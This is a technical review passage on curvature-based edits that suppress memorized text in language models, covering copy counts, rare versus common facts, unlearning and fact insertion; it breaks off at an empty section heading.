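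Whether any one passage survives the edit is weak evidence about the curvature-dilution account. The edit keeps the components that hold 60% of the curvature mass, so a passage could gain 256 times its original curvature and still fall below the cut-off. A passage can also survive for reasons unrelated to its curvature rank. Merullo and colleagues changed two matrices in each of three upper layers (23 to 25) of a 32-layer model, so the other layers may hold enough of a text for the model to recite it. Eichin and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, the loss on memorized sequences is most sensitive to changes in the lower layers.

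A good test would therefore compare many passages of the same kind with known numbers of copies. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest substitute compares ordinary corpus text with famous quotations, which one might expect to have more copies.

### Corpus text and quotations

Merullo and colleagues scored the edited models on both kinds of text. They also tested two edits that use no curvature data. One is the singular-value edit described earlier (SVD). The other is BalancedSubnet, which is given texts to forget and texts to keep, and learns which individual weights to switch off.

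| Model and edit | Exact: corpus | Exact: quotations | Loose: corpus | Loose: quotations | Distance: corpus | Distance: quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 19.04 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 0.704 | 0.625 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 6.8% | 30.4% | 0.754 | 0.560 | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 11.0% | 79.0% | 0.860 | 0.180 | 23.59 |
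| 1B, unedited | 98.46% | 98.5% | 99.38% | 98.95% | 0.005 | 0.006 | 23.19 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% | 0.761 | 0.470 | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 6.3% | 48.5% | 0.781 | 0.401 | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 5.0% | 66.0% | 0.900 | 0.250 | 25.41 |

"Exact" is the share of passages that the model still reproduces without error. "Distance" is the number of token edits between the output and the original, divided by the length of the original and averaged over passages. "Loose" is the share of passages whose individual distance is at most 0.25.

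For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corpus scores come from 500 sequences and the quotation scores from 512. With samples of that size, the gap between 3.4% and 16.1% is far too large to be due to chance, and the loose scores and distances support the same conclusion.

The sample sizes for the 1-billion-parameter model are less clear. Merullo and colleagues describe 650 corpus sequences, with 525 for tuning and 125 for scoring. But a score of 2.8% would be 3.5 sequences out of 125, whereas it matches 18 out of 650, and the unedited score of 98.46% matches 640 out of 650. The scores therefore probably include the tuning sequences. Merullo and colleagues also give the number of quotations as both 650 and 664, and the quotation scores fit 664.

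### Whether copies explain the gap

Merullo and colleagues give no copy counts for the quotations or the corpus set, and they don't claim that the quotations survive because having more copies moved them into high-curvature directions. A famous line probably occurs more often than a random memorized web page, but the corpus set may also contain notices that appear on millions of pages.

The other two edits give a better reason to doubt that the quotations survived because of their curvature. If they had, their advantage over corpus text should be largest after the edit that sorts by curvature, but it is smallest. In the larger model, quotations are recited exactly 4.7 times as often as corpus text after the curvature edit, 5.8 times after the SVD edit and 10 times after BalancedSubnet. In the smaller model, the ratios are about 10, 12 and 19. Singular values may partly follow curvature, as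 the researchers suggest, but that would not explain why the advantage is larger after the SVD edit than after the curvature edit.

The researchers tuned all three methods on corpus text, never on quotations. For the curvature edit, they used half of the corpus sequences to search over combinations of up to three layers and thresholds from 60% to 90% of the curvature mass. If recitation of quotations depends on somewhat different layers, settings chosen for web text will leave more quotations intact. BalancedSubnet, which fits its mask directly to the corpus sequences, shows the widest gap in both models, as one would expect if tuning matters.

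The comparison between model sizes is also hard to interpret. More quotations survive in the smaller model, which would fit the finding by Eichin and colleagues that other training data interferes less with memorized text in larger models. But the two edits change different layers, and the quotation sets differ because each contains only quotations that its model can recite. Oddly, the smaller model has the larger set, so the researchers may have collected or filtered the two sets differently.

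### Eight tokens against forty-eight

The recitation test is also much shorter for quotations than for corpus passages. A quotation counts as recited if its last 8 tokens match, while a corpus passage needs 48 matching tokens.

Suppose that each token survives the edit independently with probability *q*, so that a continuation of *L* tokens survives with probability *q* to the power *L*. For the larger model:

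- 16.1% over 8 tokens gives a *q* of about 0.80 for quotations;
- 3.4% over 48 tokens gives a *q* of about 0.93 for corpus text.

For the smaller model, the per-token values are about 0.85 for the quotations and 0.93 for the corpus passages. The order is therefore reversed when measured per token, with the quotations more fragile. At 0.93 per token, about 57% of the corpus passages would pass an 8-token test, whereas only 16.1% of the quotations did.

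However, tokens almost certainly don't survive independently. Some passages may survive the edit intact while others fail at once. In the extreme case, 3.4% of corpus passages survive intact and all the others fail on the first token. An 8-token test would then also give 3.4%, and the quotations would be the more robust text after all. Tokens within a passage also differ, since the second half of a long word is much easier to predict than the next noun.

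The test with shifted prompts suggests which case is closer. With unshifted prompts, the edited model matched 6.6 tokens on average. If this is the number of correct tokens before the first error, measured on the same corpus passages, the survival rate can't be a constant 0.93, which would give an average of about 13. In that case, most passages must fail earlier than that, while a few survive whole.

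A slightly better model assumes that 3.4% of passages are untouched and that each token in the rest survives with the same probability. To match the overall average of 6.6 tokens, that probability must be about 0.84, and about 27% of all the passages would then pass an 8-token test. This estimate is crude, but it still puts the corpus passages above the quotations. Scoring the corpus passages on their first 8 tokens would settle the question, and the researchers already have the outputs needed to do it.

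Dividing the distance scores by length does not remove the problem. If a model gets the first 6 tokens right and the rest wrong, it has matched three quarters of an 8-token quotation but only an eighth of a 48-token corpus passage. The same resistance to the edit therefore gives quotations a much smaller distance. The loose score has the same problem, since it allows 2 edits in a quotation and 12 in a corpus passage.

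Merullo and colleagues twice describe a prefix of 64 tokens and a continuation of 48, but once give a prefix of 48 and a continuation of 64. If the continuation has 64 tokens, the survival rate per token for corpus text rises to about 0.95, which strengthens the reversal.

The prompts also differ. Corpus passages always have a fixed number of tokens before the continuation. For quotations, the prompt is everything except the last 8 tokens, and some quotations are only 9 tokens long, which leaves a one-token prompt. A short prompt gives the model less to identify the text by, which should make quotations harder to recite. But the end of a well-formed sentence may be easier to guess than the middle of a web page, even for a model that has not memorized it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

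### What deduplication did to the test set

Merullo and colleagues write that they "aggressively deduplicated" the corpus sequences. They did this to the test set, not the training corpus, so the memorized text could still have appeared many times in training.

The sampling method should favour repeated text. The researchers sampled passages from documents and kept those that the model could recite, so a text that occurs in many documents had more chances to enter the sample. If they searched one document in a thousand, for example, a text with a single copy would have a 0.1% chance of turning up, while a text with 1,000 copies would have a 63% chance. Deduplication then counts each text once, but repeated texts are still more likely to be included.

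The published samples of the models' output fit this expectation. Some look like text that a website places on every page:

- The larger model continued an advertisement for family-history records with "With historical records, you do." After the edit it wrote "What if you could know when and where" instead.
- The smaller model had memorized a notice asking users to "upgrade Flash or install Chrome". After the edit, the notice asked them to "upgrade Flash to use this tool".

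If such notices have thousands of copies, repetition did not prevent their removal. It may still have moved them much higher in the curvature spectrum, but not as far as the cut-off. By the earlier estimates, a passage may need to make up a sizeable fraction of a percent of the training data before it ranks as high as a shared mechanism.

### The preamble and other familiar passages

Merullo and colleagues also prompted the models with well-known openings and published about 50 characters of each continuation. Passages this familiar must occur many times on the web, but the researchers note that the models have not necessarily memorized them.

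| Passage | 7B model after the curvature edit | 1B model after the curvature edit |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the US Constitution | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The witches' chant in *Macbeth* | Repeats "toil and trouble" | Repeats "double toil and trouble" |
| Opening of the first *Harry Potter* book | Places Privet Drive in London | Places the family in "the village of Barnsley" |
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | Unchanged | The dog becomes a "lazy gray dog" |
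| "Lorem Ipsum" | Loses the sentence about dummy text | No result |

Repetition could explain why the preamble survives, since the text appears in textbooks, court opinions and many web pages. It also survives the SVD edit and BalancedSubnet in both models, so its survival doesn't depend on sorting by curvature. Its prompt is the longest of the five, at 15 words, and the published continuation covers only five words, up to "domestic Tranquility". Whether the edited models could recite 48 tokens of it is unknown.

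The result for the prompt "Lorem Ipsum" suggests that some heavily repeated text does not survive. Designers paste this placeholder text into unfinished pages, often with the explanation that it "is simply dummy text of the printing and typesetting industry", which is probably one of the most copied sentences in English. The unedited model produced this explanation, while the edited model wrote about "the first of the two parts of the title". However, the prompt was only two words long, and web pages continue those words in several ways. The edit may have made this continuation less likely relative to the others without removing the memorized sentence. A longer prompt would distinguish these two possibilities.

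Given the chant from *Macbeth*, both models stop before "Fire burn and cauldron bubble" and repeat words from the prompt. An edited model may fall back on repeating earlier text when it can no longer recall the next line. Repetition is useful in almost any document, so the ability to do it is plausibly a high-curvature mechanism. The prompt also contains a repeated word, which would make a loop more likely.

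The two models differ on the *Harry Potter* opening because the smaller one had the wording wrong even before the edit, so we can learn little from its result about the removal of memorized text. The larger model recited the opening correctly before the edit. Afterward, it inserted one wrong word and then returned to the original wording with "were proud to say that they". This output would fail an exact test, even though most of the sentence survived.

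The number of copies does not easily explain which of these passages survive. The preamble does, but the dummy-text sentence, which may be more common, does not. Repetition could still matter, because the passages also differ in prompt length, the number of competing continuations, and how well each model had memorized them before the removal.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Bernstein and colleagues have done the most thorough independent work on the method, using the exact Fisher matrix of each layer in small networks. Besides the image classifiers described earlier, they trained a three-block transformer to infer a hidden rule from examples. Each prompt listed input-output pairs generated by one of a fixed set of *M* linear rules, and the model had to predict the last output. When *M* was small, the model first learned to infer new rules, but with longer training it memorized the training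 rules and became worse at new ones.

Bernstein and colleagues then kept only the top Fisher directions of one layer at a time. Doing this in the feed-forward layer of the second block made the model better at new rules and worse at the memorized ones. It closed about half the gap to the model's best performance earlier in training. Doing it in any of the other layers made the model worse at both kinds of rule.

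This experiment is relevant to repetition because each memorized rule supplied 1/*M* of the training prompts, a large share when *M* is small. With 100 rules, each would supply 1%, a far larger share than almost any passage has of the text on the web. The memorized rules nevertheless depended on low-curvature directions. This is consistent with the dilution argument, because a general method for inferring rules applies to every prompt and so has *M* times the share of any single rule. But the inputs were new each time, so the prompts for one rule resemble near-duplicates more than exact copies. Bernstein and colleagues also did not make some rules more common than others.

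At least one public code repository, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, reimplements the curvature edit for a language model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Its documentation lists the original work's results as the expected ones, with exact recitation falling from about 98% to about 3%. The repository could be used to replicate those results, but it reports no new measurements.

The repository also includes a second way to rank the components of a weight matrix. The original edit ranks each component by its curvature, λᵢμⱼ, while the new formula uses λᵢμⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ², where *C*ᵢⱼ is how much of the weight matrix lies along that component. Deleting a component moves the weights by *C*ᵢⱼ, so if K-FAC is accurate and the slope is zero, the loss rises by about half of λᵢμⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ². The new formula therefore ranks components by how much removing them should raise the average loss.

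In the toy model of saturation, more copies barely change the curvature of a well-learned text, but they keep increasing the weight that stores it. Ranking by λᵢμⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ² should then protect text with many copies more than ranking by curvature alone does. If the two rankings led to the same passages being removed, this explanation would look less likely.

Researchers could also test this more directly by counting the copies of each test sequence in OLMo-2's public training data and sorting the results by count. This would show whether survival rises with repetition at all, though it would not separate the effect of repetition from that of other differences between texts. The test would take little compute. According to the repository, collecting the curvature data takes about two hours on an A100 GPU, finding memorized sequences about one hour, and running the experiments about two.

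Exact recitation can change for trivial reasons. Eichin and colleagues tried to confirm a published list of sequences memorized by the Pythia models, but the models failed to recite about 10% to 20% of the sample exactly. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, which they attribute to small numerical differences in hardware and software. Replications of the curvature edit should therefore score the unedited model on the same machine and report token-by-token results alongside exact matches.

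### Models with known copy counts

Separating the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text requires models whose training data had texts inserted a randomly assigned number of times. Wei and colleagues' Hubble models are the best candidates. To keep the counts accurate, they searched the rest of the training data for documents that matched the inserted texts and removed 7,540 of them. They also trained a matching model without the insertions for each combination of model size and corpus size.

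Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the inserted texts, how often the models preferred them to alternatives, and how well the models could generate them. They also tested membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to infer whether a text was in its training data. For passages from little-known books, a simple loss-based version did little better than guessing at 1 or 4 copies in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 at 16 copies and above 0.99 at 64.

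These results limit what the curvature edit could show on the same models, because the edit can only stop a model from reciting text it already recites. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, exact recitation of Wikipedia passages began to rise noticeably at 16 copies, so a test based on recitation could compare only 16, 64 and 256 copies. Without saturation, the exact curvature should grow 16-fold over that range, and the K-FAC score 256-fold in the idealized case. Such growth should be easy to measure, although even at 256 copies a passage's curvature would still be far below that of the shared mechanisms.

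Measuring loss instead of recitation would allow the test to include texts with lower repetition counts. Researchers could apply the edit to a model trained with the insertions and to its twin trained without them, and compare how much the loss on each text rises. The rise in the twin's loss would measure the general damage from the edit. Measuring loss would also detect text that a model has memorized but doesn't produce. There is a precedent in image generation, where López Amado and colleagues' stability score flagged 88.2% of the added coloured digits that never appeared among 100,000 generated images.

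Six smaller Hubble models received the insertions only during particular parts of training. They could help separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of the model's certainty. A text inserted in the first quarter of training has as many copies as one inserted in the last quarter, but the model has largely forgotten the earlier text. If the number of copies alone determined curvature, the two texts should rank about equally, as long as the sample used to measure curvature contains both in the same proportion.

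Wei and colleagues also tried three existing methods for removing chosen texts from the 8-billion-parameter model. They targeted half of the texts with 256 copies and tried to preserve the other half. No method succeeded, because each also damaged the texts meant to be preserved. Heavily repeated texts could therefore be removed, but it was hard to remove some without affecting others. None of the three methods ranks weights by curvature.

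*FictionalQA* uses a different kind of control, documents about invented events. It fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches of 5% fiction and 95% web text, and measured how often the models reproduced the last 50 tokens of each document. The rate stayed near zero for documents held out of training, so correct completions reflect memorization rather than good guessing. The documents repeat because training passes over them many times. Since fiction always fills 5% of each batch, documents in a smaller collection repeat more often and each makes up a larger share of the training data. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of the number of exposures from the effect of share, although the same data would allow it.

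Zhang and Emami (2026) took a third approach in *Memory Dial*, keeping exposure constant and changing the training loss. They mixed ordinary cross-entropy with a scaled version that multiplies the model's scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities, and varied the proportions. Across six models, accuracy on test questions inserted into the training data rose with the share of the scaled loss, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed about the same. Frequent sequences were easier to memorize than rare ones at every setting they compared, but the gap in loss between the two shrank from about 4.4 to 2.5 as the scaled version became dominant.

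Such models could help test saturation, since they differ in how well they have memorized a text but not in how often they were trained on it. But the new loss has a different curvature, so researchers would have to measure every model's curvature under ordinary cross-entropy.

No published study appears to have computed the curvature spectrum of the Hubble models or of the models in the other two projects. The closest measurement that groups sequences by number of copies comes from Eichin and colleagues, who recorded the length of the loss gradient for memorized sequences in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A longer gradient means the loss on a sequence is more sensitive to changes in the weights. Sequences with more than five copies had the longest gradients on average, while memorized sequences with fewer copies had shorter ones late in training.

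Saturation would suggest the opposite, because the gradient on a token shrinks as the model becomes certain of it. But gradient length differs from curvature. Eichin and colleagues also averaged the gradient over all the tokens in a sequence, so a few uncertain tokens, such as those at the start, could dominate the average even if the model predicts the rest almost perfectly.

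## Rare facts and common facts

People can state the same fact in many ways. Thousands of documents give the location of the Eiffel Tower, but few use the same sentence. If the dilution argument applies to facts, the relevant count is the number of documents that state a fact in any wording. A fact that appears in few training documents should depend on low-curvature directions, and each restatement in new words should add curvature to whatever the wordings share.

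The formula for near-duplicates gives a rough size for this effect. If the gradients of the examples that state a fact have a cosine of 0.3, the direction they share has a curvature of 6.7*h*/*N* when the fact appears in 20 documents. When it appears in 20,000, the curvature is about 6,000*h*/*N*, nearly 900 times as much. The directions for single wordings have a curvature of 0.7*h*/*N* in both cases.

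The curvature edit should therefore affect an unusual sentence about a famous fact differently from the fact itself. If the model has memorized an odd phrase about the Eiffel Tower from a single memoir, the edit should remove the phrase but leave the model able to state that the tower is in Paris. Conversely, a small firm may print its founding year in the same words at the foot of 10,000 web pages. Like any text repeated exactly, the footer gains curvature, but perhaps only along directions that help the model continue the footer. The model might recite it and still be unable to answer a question about when the firm began.

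Facts may also saturate less than memorized passages. After "the capital of France is", one document continues with "Paris" and another with "home to" or "a city of", so the model's next-token prediction can't become certain, however often the fact appears in training. By the earlier argument about conflicting continuations, a common fact should keep more curvature per statement than a licence header does.

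### Question answering after the edit

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on factual questions. In closed-book tests the model has to answer from its weights, while in open-book tests the prompt supplies a source text or a supporting fact.

| Test | Help in the prompt | Before the edit | After the edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | None | 0.807 | 0.598 | 74% |
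| TriviaQA | None | 0.780 | 0.648 | 83% |
| Relations | None | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
| TriviaQA | Source text | 0.760 | 0.720 | 95% |
| OpenBookQA | None | 0.804 | 0.800 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | Supporting fact | 0.888 | 0.894 | 101% |

On TriviaQA, the edited model loses 17% of its score when it has to remember the answer and 5% when it can look the answer up, so most of the loss comes from recall rather than from trouble reading the questions. The score falls most on PopQA, which was built to include many little-known people and works, as one would expect if the edit harms rare facts the most. The OpenBookQA score hardly changes, even when the model can't look anything up. Its questions cover elementary science, which many documents explain, but they are also multiple-choice, and a model can often pick the right option from a weak memory.

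The activations in the edited layers support the same conclusion. TriviaQA questions differed from ordinary text in much the same way as memorized passages did, while OpenBookQA questions were more like ordinary text. Memorized passages activated the bottom half of the curvature directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions did. This is evidence about where factual recall lies in the curvature spectrum, but Merullo and colleagues did not measure rare and common facts separately here.

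It is less clear that sorting by curvature makes facts vulnerable. BalancedSubnet, which reduced recitation of corpus text almost as much, left PopQA at 0.779 and TriviaQA at 0.766, so an edit can evidently remove recitation without losing much factual recall. But the listed Relations score for BalancedSubnet is 0.268, against 74.855 for the unedited model. That is a large loss whether 0.268 is a percentage or a fraction, and it is hard to reconcile with the other two scores. The benchmark table also omits the singular-value edit, which would have been the better control.

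The closest thing to a comparison of rare and common facts comes from the Relations dataset, which groups facts into 26 kinds, such as a country and its capital. Accuracy fell by 78% from its baseline on matching companies to their chief executives, which Merullo and colleagues describe as among the least frequent relations. It changed by only a few points, in either direction, on the largest cities of countries and the lead singers of bands, which they describe as among the most frequent.

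### What the order of the relations measures

The researchers ordered the relations by how readily an earlier model, OLMo-1, had formed linear structure for each, instead of counting how often these facts occur in OLMo-2's training data. They assumed that the two models' training data, though different, were similar enough for the order to carry over. The order comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a fact's frequency affects the way a model represents it.

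When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it forms an internal vector **s** for the subject at some middle layer and a final vector **o**, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. For some relations, however, one linear map does nearly the same job for almost every subject:

**o** ≈ *W***s** + *b*

The researchers fitted *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation. They then used the map to alter the vector for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The share of successful swaps is the relation's causality score.

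The researchers measured frequency by counting how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Across relations, the average count correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality was above 0.9 on average for relations whose pairs co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Relations that passed the threshold early in training also had their linear maps early. This pattern resembles the threshold at which a repeated text stands out from the background, but the researchers measured representations, not curvature.

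Linear structure is a reasonable stand-in for frequency when comparing whole relations, where the correlation is 0.82, although about a third of the variance remains unexplained. It is a poor stand-in for single facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues trained a regression to predict counts from measures of linear structure. It predicted how often a subject and object occur together little better than always guessing the average. Its predictions of how often the object alone occurs were better, but some were far off. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

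Some relations also break the pattern. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation 84% of the time after five examples, even though causality was only 44%. A model can therefore recall rare facts accurately without a shared linear map for them.

That matters because the map might protect a relation from the edit. If the model uses one map for all countries, then every sentence about any country's largest city adds curvature to it, and the edit should preserve the map even for countries that few documents mention. For a relation without such a map, the model has to rely on separate components for separate facts. The edit changes only late layers, so it may damage the step that reads a fact out more than the place where the model stores it. On this account, recall of company chief executives would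 suffer because those facts lack shared structure, and frequency would matter only because it helps such structure form.

Some answers are also easier to guess than others. A country's largest city is often its capital or the city that people mention most, whereas almost any name could belong to a chief executive. In the relation that matches landmarks to continents, 74% of the answers are Antarctica. Merullo, Smith and colleagues dropped this relation for that reason, but the curvature study probably kept it, because it describes its test as using all 26 factual relations. Companies also replace their chief executives, so training documents name different people for the same company. The model may therefore give the scored answer only slightly more probability than another name, in which case even mild damage could change its answer.

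Comparing facts within one relation would remove much of this confounding. Every company–executive pair has the same type of answer and the same linear map, if there is one, but some companies are far more famous than others. If frequency protects facts from the edit, the famous pairs should survive. Counting mentions is feasible, since Merullo, Smith and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors. Researchers would also need to match the facts on the unedited model's confidence, because facts recalled with low confidence are easy to lose.

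### Frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) studies unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove particular knowledge. It uses real counts to compare facts that appeared often in a model's training text with facts that appeared rarely.

The researchers first trained small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave facts such as a person's birthday, university and employer. For one group of people, the researchers included ten times as many biographies, which repeated the same facts in newly drawn sentence templates. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about either this group or an equally large group without the extra biographies, while continuing to train them on questions about other people.

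For the employer attribute in the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to fill in the employer from the start of a biography, it retained about 20 points more accuracy on the frequent group. The difference persisted in larger models and with a second unlearning method. A third method, which taught the models to reply "I don't know", left biography completion above 98% for both groups, so it had suppressed the answers without removing the facts.

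The second experiment used real facts in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often each subject and answer occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, and compared frequent with infrequent facts in three sets:

| Set | Median count, infrequent | Median count, frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts (ZsRE) | 226 | 185,913 |
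| Books and authors | 124 | 21,362 |

In all three sets, frequent facts were harder to remove than infrequent ones for a similar loss of general ability. Sometimes the model stopped giving frequent facts when answering questions but still labeled them as true, scoring at least 99% on a true-or-false test. Even the infrequent capitals had a median of nearly 5,000 co-occurrences, so frequency seems to keep strengthening facts that are already common.

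This supports the view that frequency makes knowledge harder to remove, but not that curvature is the reason. In the toy model of saturation, repetition increases the weight that stores an example, and gradient ascent, the main unlearning method here, starts with a slope of 1 − *p*. A fact the model holds at *p* = 0.999 therefore begins to move ten times more slowly than one at 0.99, whatever the aggregate curvature. The training that protected other knowledge also could not have directly caused the difference through curvature, because it used questions about other people and other facts. The many statements of a frequent fact therefore added nothing to the loss that resisted the change.

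The frequent group of biographies also had both more exposures and more wordings, so the effects of the two can't be separated. According to the near-duplicate formula, ten exact copies would give a biography's direction even more curvature than ten reworded versions, but the copies might tie the facts to one wording. Adding a group with ten exact copies would show whether more exposures or more wordings make facts hard to remove.

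### Token frequency and the Hessian

Kunstner and colleagues measured curvature directly, but for frequent next tokens rather than facts. Besides the linear classifier described earlier, they measured it in the last layers of an image network trained on handwritten digits, a larger image network trained on ImageNet, and a small language transformer. In the digit experiment, 10 classes had about 5,000 images each and about 10,000 classes had 5 each.

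Training the linear classifier with Adam brought *p* close to 1 for the rarest classes but left it lower for the frequent ones. Plain gradient descent does the opposite, learning frequent classes first. With Adam, saturation should therefore leave the rarest classes with even less curvature than their small share implies.

The researchers also proved a result for the case where all examples in a class are exact copies. Under gradient flow, the loss on a class with share π falls as 1/(π*t*). Under sign descent, a simplified, extreme form of Adam, it falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π. When a class is well learned, its aggregate curvature is about π times its loss. Curvature therefore plateaus across frequencies under gradient flow and is proportional to frequency under sign descent, which agrees with the toy derivation.

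These results are hard to apply to obscure facts because the formula that links a class's curvature to its share of the data assumes that the share is much larger than 1 divided by the number of classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token would have to occur far more than 20 million times in a trillion tokens, and few executives' surnames appear nearly that often. For rarer tokens, most of the curvature may come from contexts where some other token comes next.

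A rare fact can also involve a common word, such as "bronze." In the data that Krishnan and colleagues used, "bronze" occurs near the name of the Tian Tan Buddha, a bronze statue, only 239 times. The output weights for "bronze" would have plenty of curvature from other sentences, but the link between the statue and its material might have very little. The curvature edit changes weights inside the network, where such links probably lie, so measurements in the output layer cannot show how the edit affects them.

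### Writing new facts into flat directions

If rare facts lie in low-curvature directions, an edit that removes unwanted recitation will also remove some true and useful knowledge. Curvature alone can't be used to distinguish a private phone number from the name of a village's only doctor, since each may appear in only one document. Anyone using the edit would have to accept the loss, restore the facts afterwards or let the model look them up. Judging by the open-book scores, lookup would probably work fairly well.

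The same geometry can be useful for adding knowledge. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, deliberately write new facts into low-curvature directions, because moving the weights there should disturb little else. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a sample of Wikipedia text through the model and compute the K-FAC matrices for five feed-forward layers.
2. Find the high-curvature pairs that together hold a chosen fraction of the curvature.
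3. Fine-tune the model on the new facts, but remove the part of each gradient that lies along those pairs before updating the weights.

CrispEdit therefore trains in the kind of directions that the curvature edit deletes.

Ikram and colleagues used the ZsRE question set to make 3,000 edits to Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. With prompts that set up a question-and-answer format, the edited model gave the new answer to 80.5% of the original questions and 69.0% of paraphrased ones, compared with about 2% before. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69.5, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 73.5 to 76.0. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 46.8% on the original questions and lowered the GSM8K score to 50.0.

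These results show that low-curvature directions can hold thousands of facts in a form that survives rewording, but not that pretraining puts rare facts there. The new facts were somewhat tied to the format of the prompt. On another set, WikiBigEdit, the model gave the new answer 77.0% of the time in the question-and-answer format but only 28.4% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning showed a larger relative drop, from 23.3% to 4.2%, so the use of low-curvature directions probably doesn't cause this dependence on format.

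K-FAC found flat directions reasonably well in a smaller experiment. Ikram and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, restricting the second round of training to directions that were flat for the digits. K-FAC gave a trade-off between old and new accuracy close to that of the exact Gauss-Newton matrix, and better than that of a method that used only the activations. K-FAC's errors may matter more for rare text in a language model.

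A direct test would be to apply the curvature edit to the layers that CrispEdit had changed, using the same Wikipedia sample. The facts CrispEdit inserted should disappear first. Researchers could then insert some facts with CrispEdit and others by ordinary fine-tuning, match them for accuracy, and compare how many of each survive the edit. No one appears to have tried this.

CrispEdit might also overwrite rare facts that the model already had. The study's general benchmarks cover broad knowledge, instruction-following, common misconceptions, science and mathematics, so their scores would hardly change if the model lost a few thousand obscure names. There are a great many flat directions, so new facts may seldom interfere with old ones. Running PopQA before and after the 3,000 changes, with the questions sorted by how often each fact occurs in a public training corpus, would show whether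 rare facts were lost.

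## How the choice of reference data changes the answer

Aggregate curvature depends on both the model and the dataset, so the same direction in a model's weights can be sharp on one dataset and flat on another. The formula *mh*/*N* uses the number of copies in the training data, but researchers measure curvature on a far smaller sample, the reference data, which may contain no copies of a passage that appears thousands of times in training.

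### What 20 million tokens can contain

Merullo and colleagues collected their curvature statistics from about 20 million tokens, split into roughly 39,000 sequences of 512. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens. Pretraining accounted for 3.90 trillion, about 95% of it from the DCLM-Baseline collection of web pages. The other 150 billion tokens were split equally among three shorter runs, and the team averaged the resulting models.

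If the sample is drawn at random from all this text, it contains about one token in 200,000, so a text with *m* copies appears in it about *m*/200,000 times on average.

| Copies in training | Expected occurrences in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 99% |

Hardly any documents have 200,000 copies. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso et al., 2024) grouped near-identical documents in DCLM-Baseline and found that the number of groups drops sharply above about 100 copies. The largest group, an advertisement that seems to be for a computer-security product, had about a million copies. At roughly 75 tokens per copy, it makes up about 0.002% of the collection, far below the 0.4% that a passage needed to match a shared direction in the earlier example. However, this grouping would miss notices that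 websites place inside otherwise different pages, and some of those may be more common.

Counting near-duplicates makes little difference. Shilov and colleagues estimated that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has about 20,000 near-duplicates, but together these would occur only about 0.1 times in the sample on average.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) shows the same thing by simulating a web corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document has 100 copies. In a random subset of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appears only once. Merullo and colleagues sampled a fraction of their corpus that was one tenth as large.

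A random sample still gives the right curvature on average. But for a text with 10,000 copies, about 95% of draws contain no copy of it, and most of the others give it about 20 times too much weight. The measured curvature along the directions of nearly all repeated text therefore comes from other text. If a repeated text ranks high, it shares directions with common text, and its rank is almost no guide to its copy count. Copies can still affect the result through training, because they influence which model weights store the text and how large those weights become.

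The Hubble models would have the same problem. A text that appears 256 times in 100 billion tokens also has an expected count of about 0.05 in a sample of 20 million tokens. Researchers would need to sample about 4 billion tokens to expect ten copies.

Reweighting would take less computation. Because the Fisher matrix is an average, researchers could measure it separately on ordinary text and on the repeated passage, then add the two with weights 1 − *s* and *s*, where *s* is the passage's share of the training data. For K-FAC, they would combine the activation matrices and the gradient matrices separately, using the same weights, before multiplying the two results. Nobody appears to have varied *s* in this calculation while keeping the model fixed, which would separate the effect of copies on the average from their effect on what the model learned.

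### Which text the sample came from

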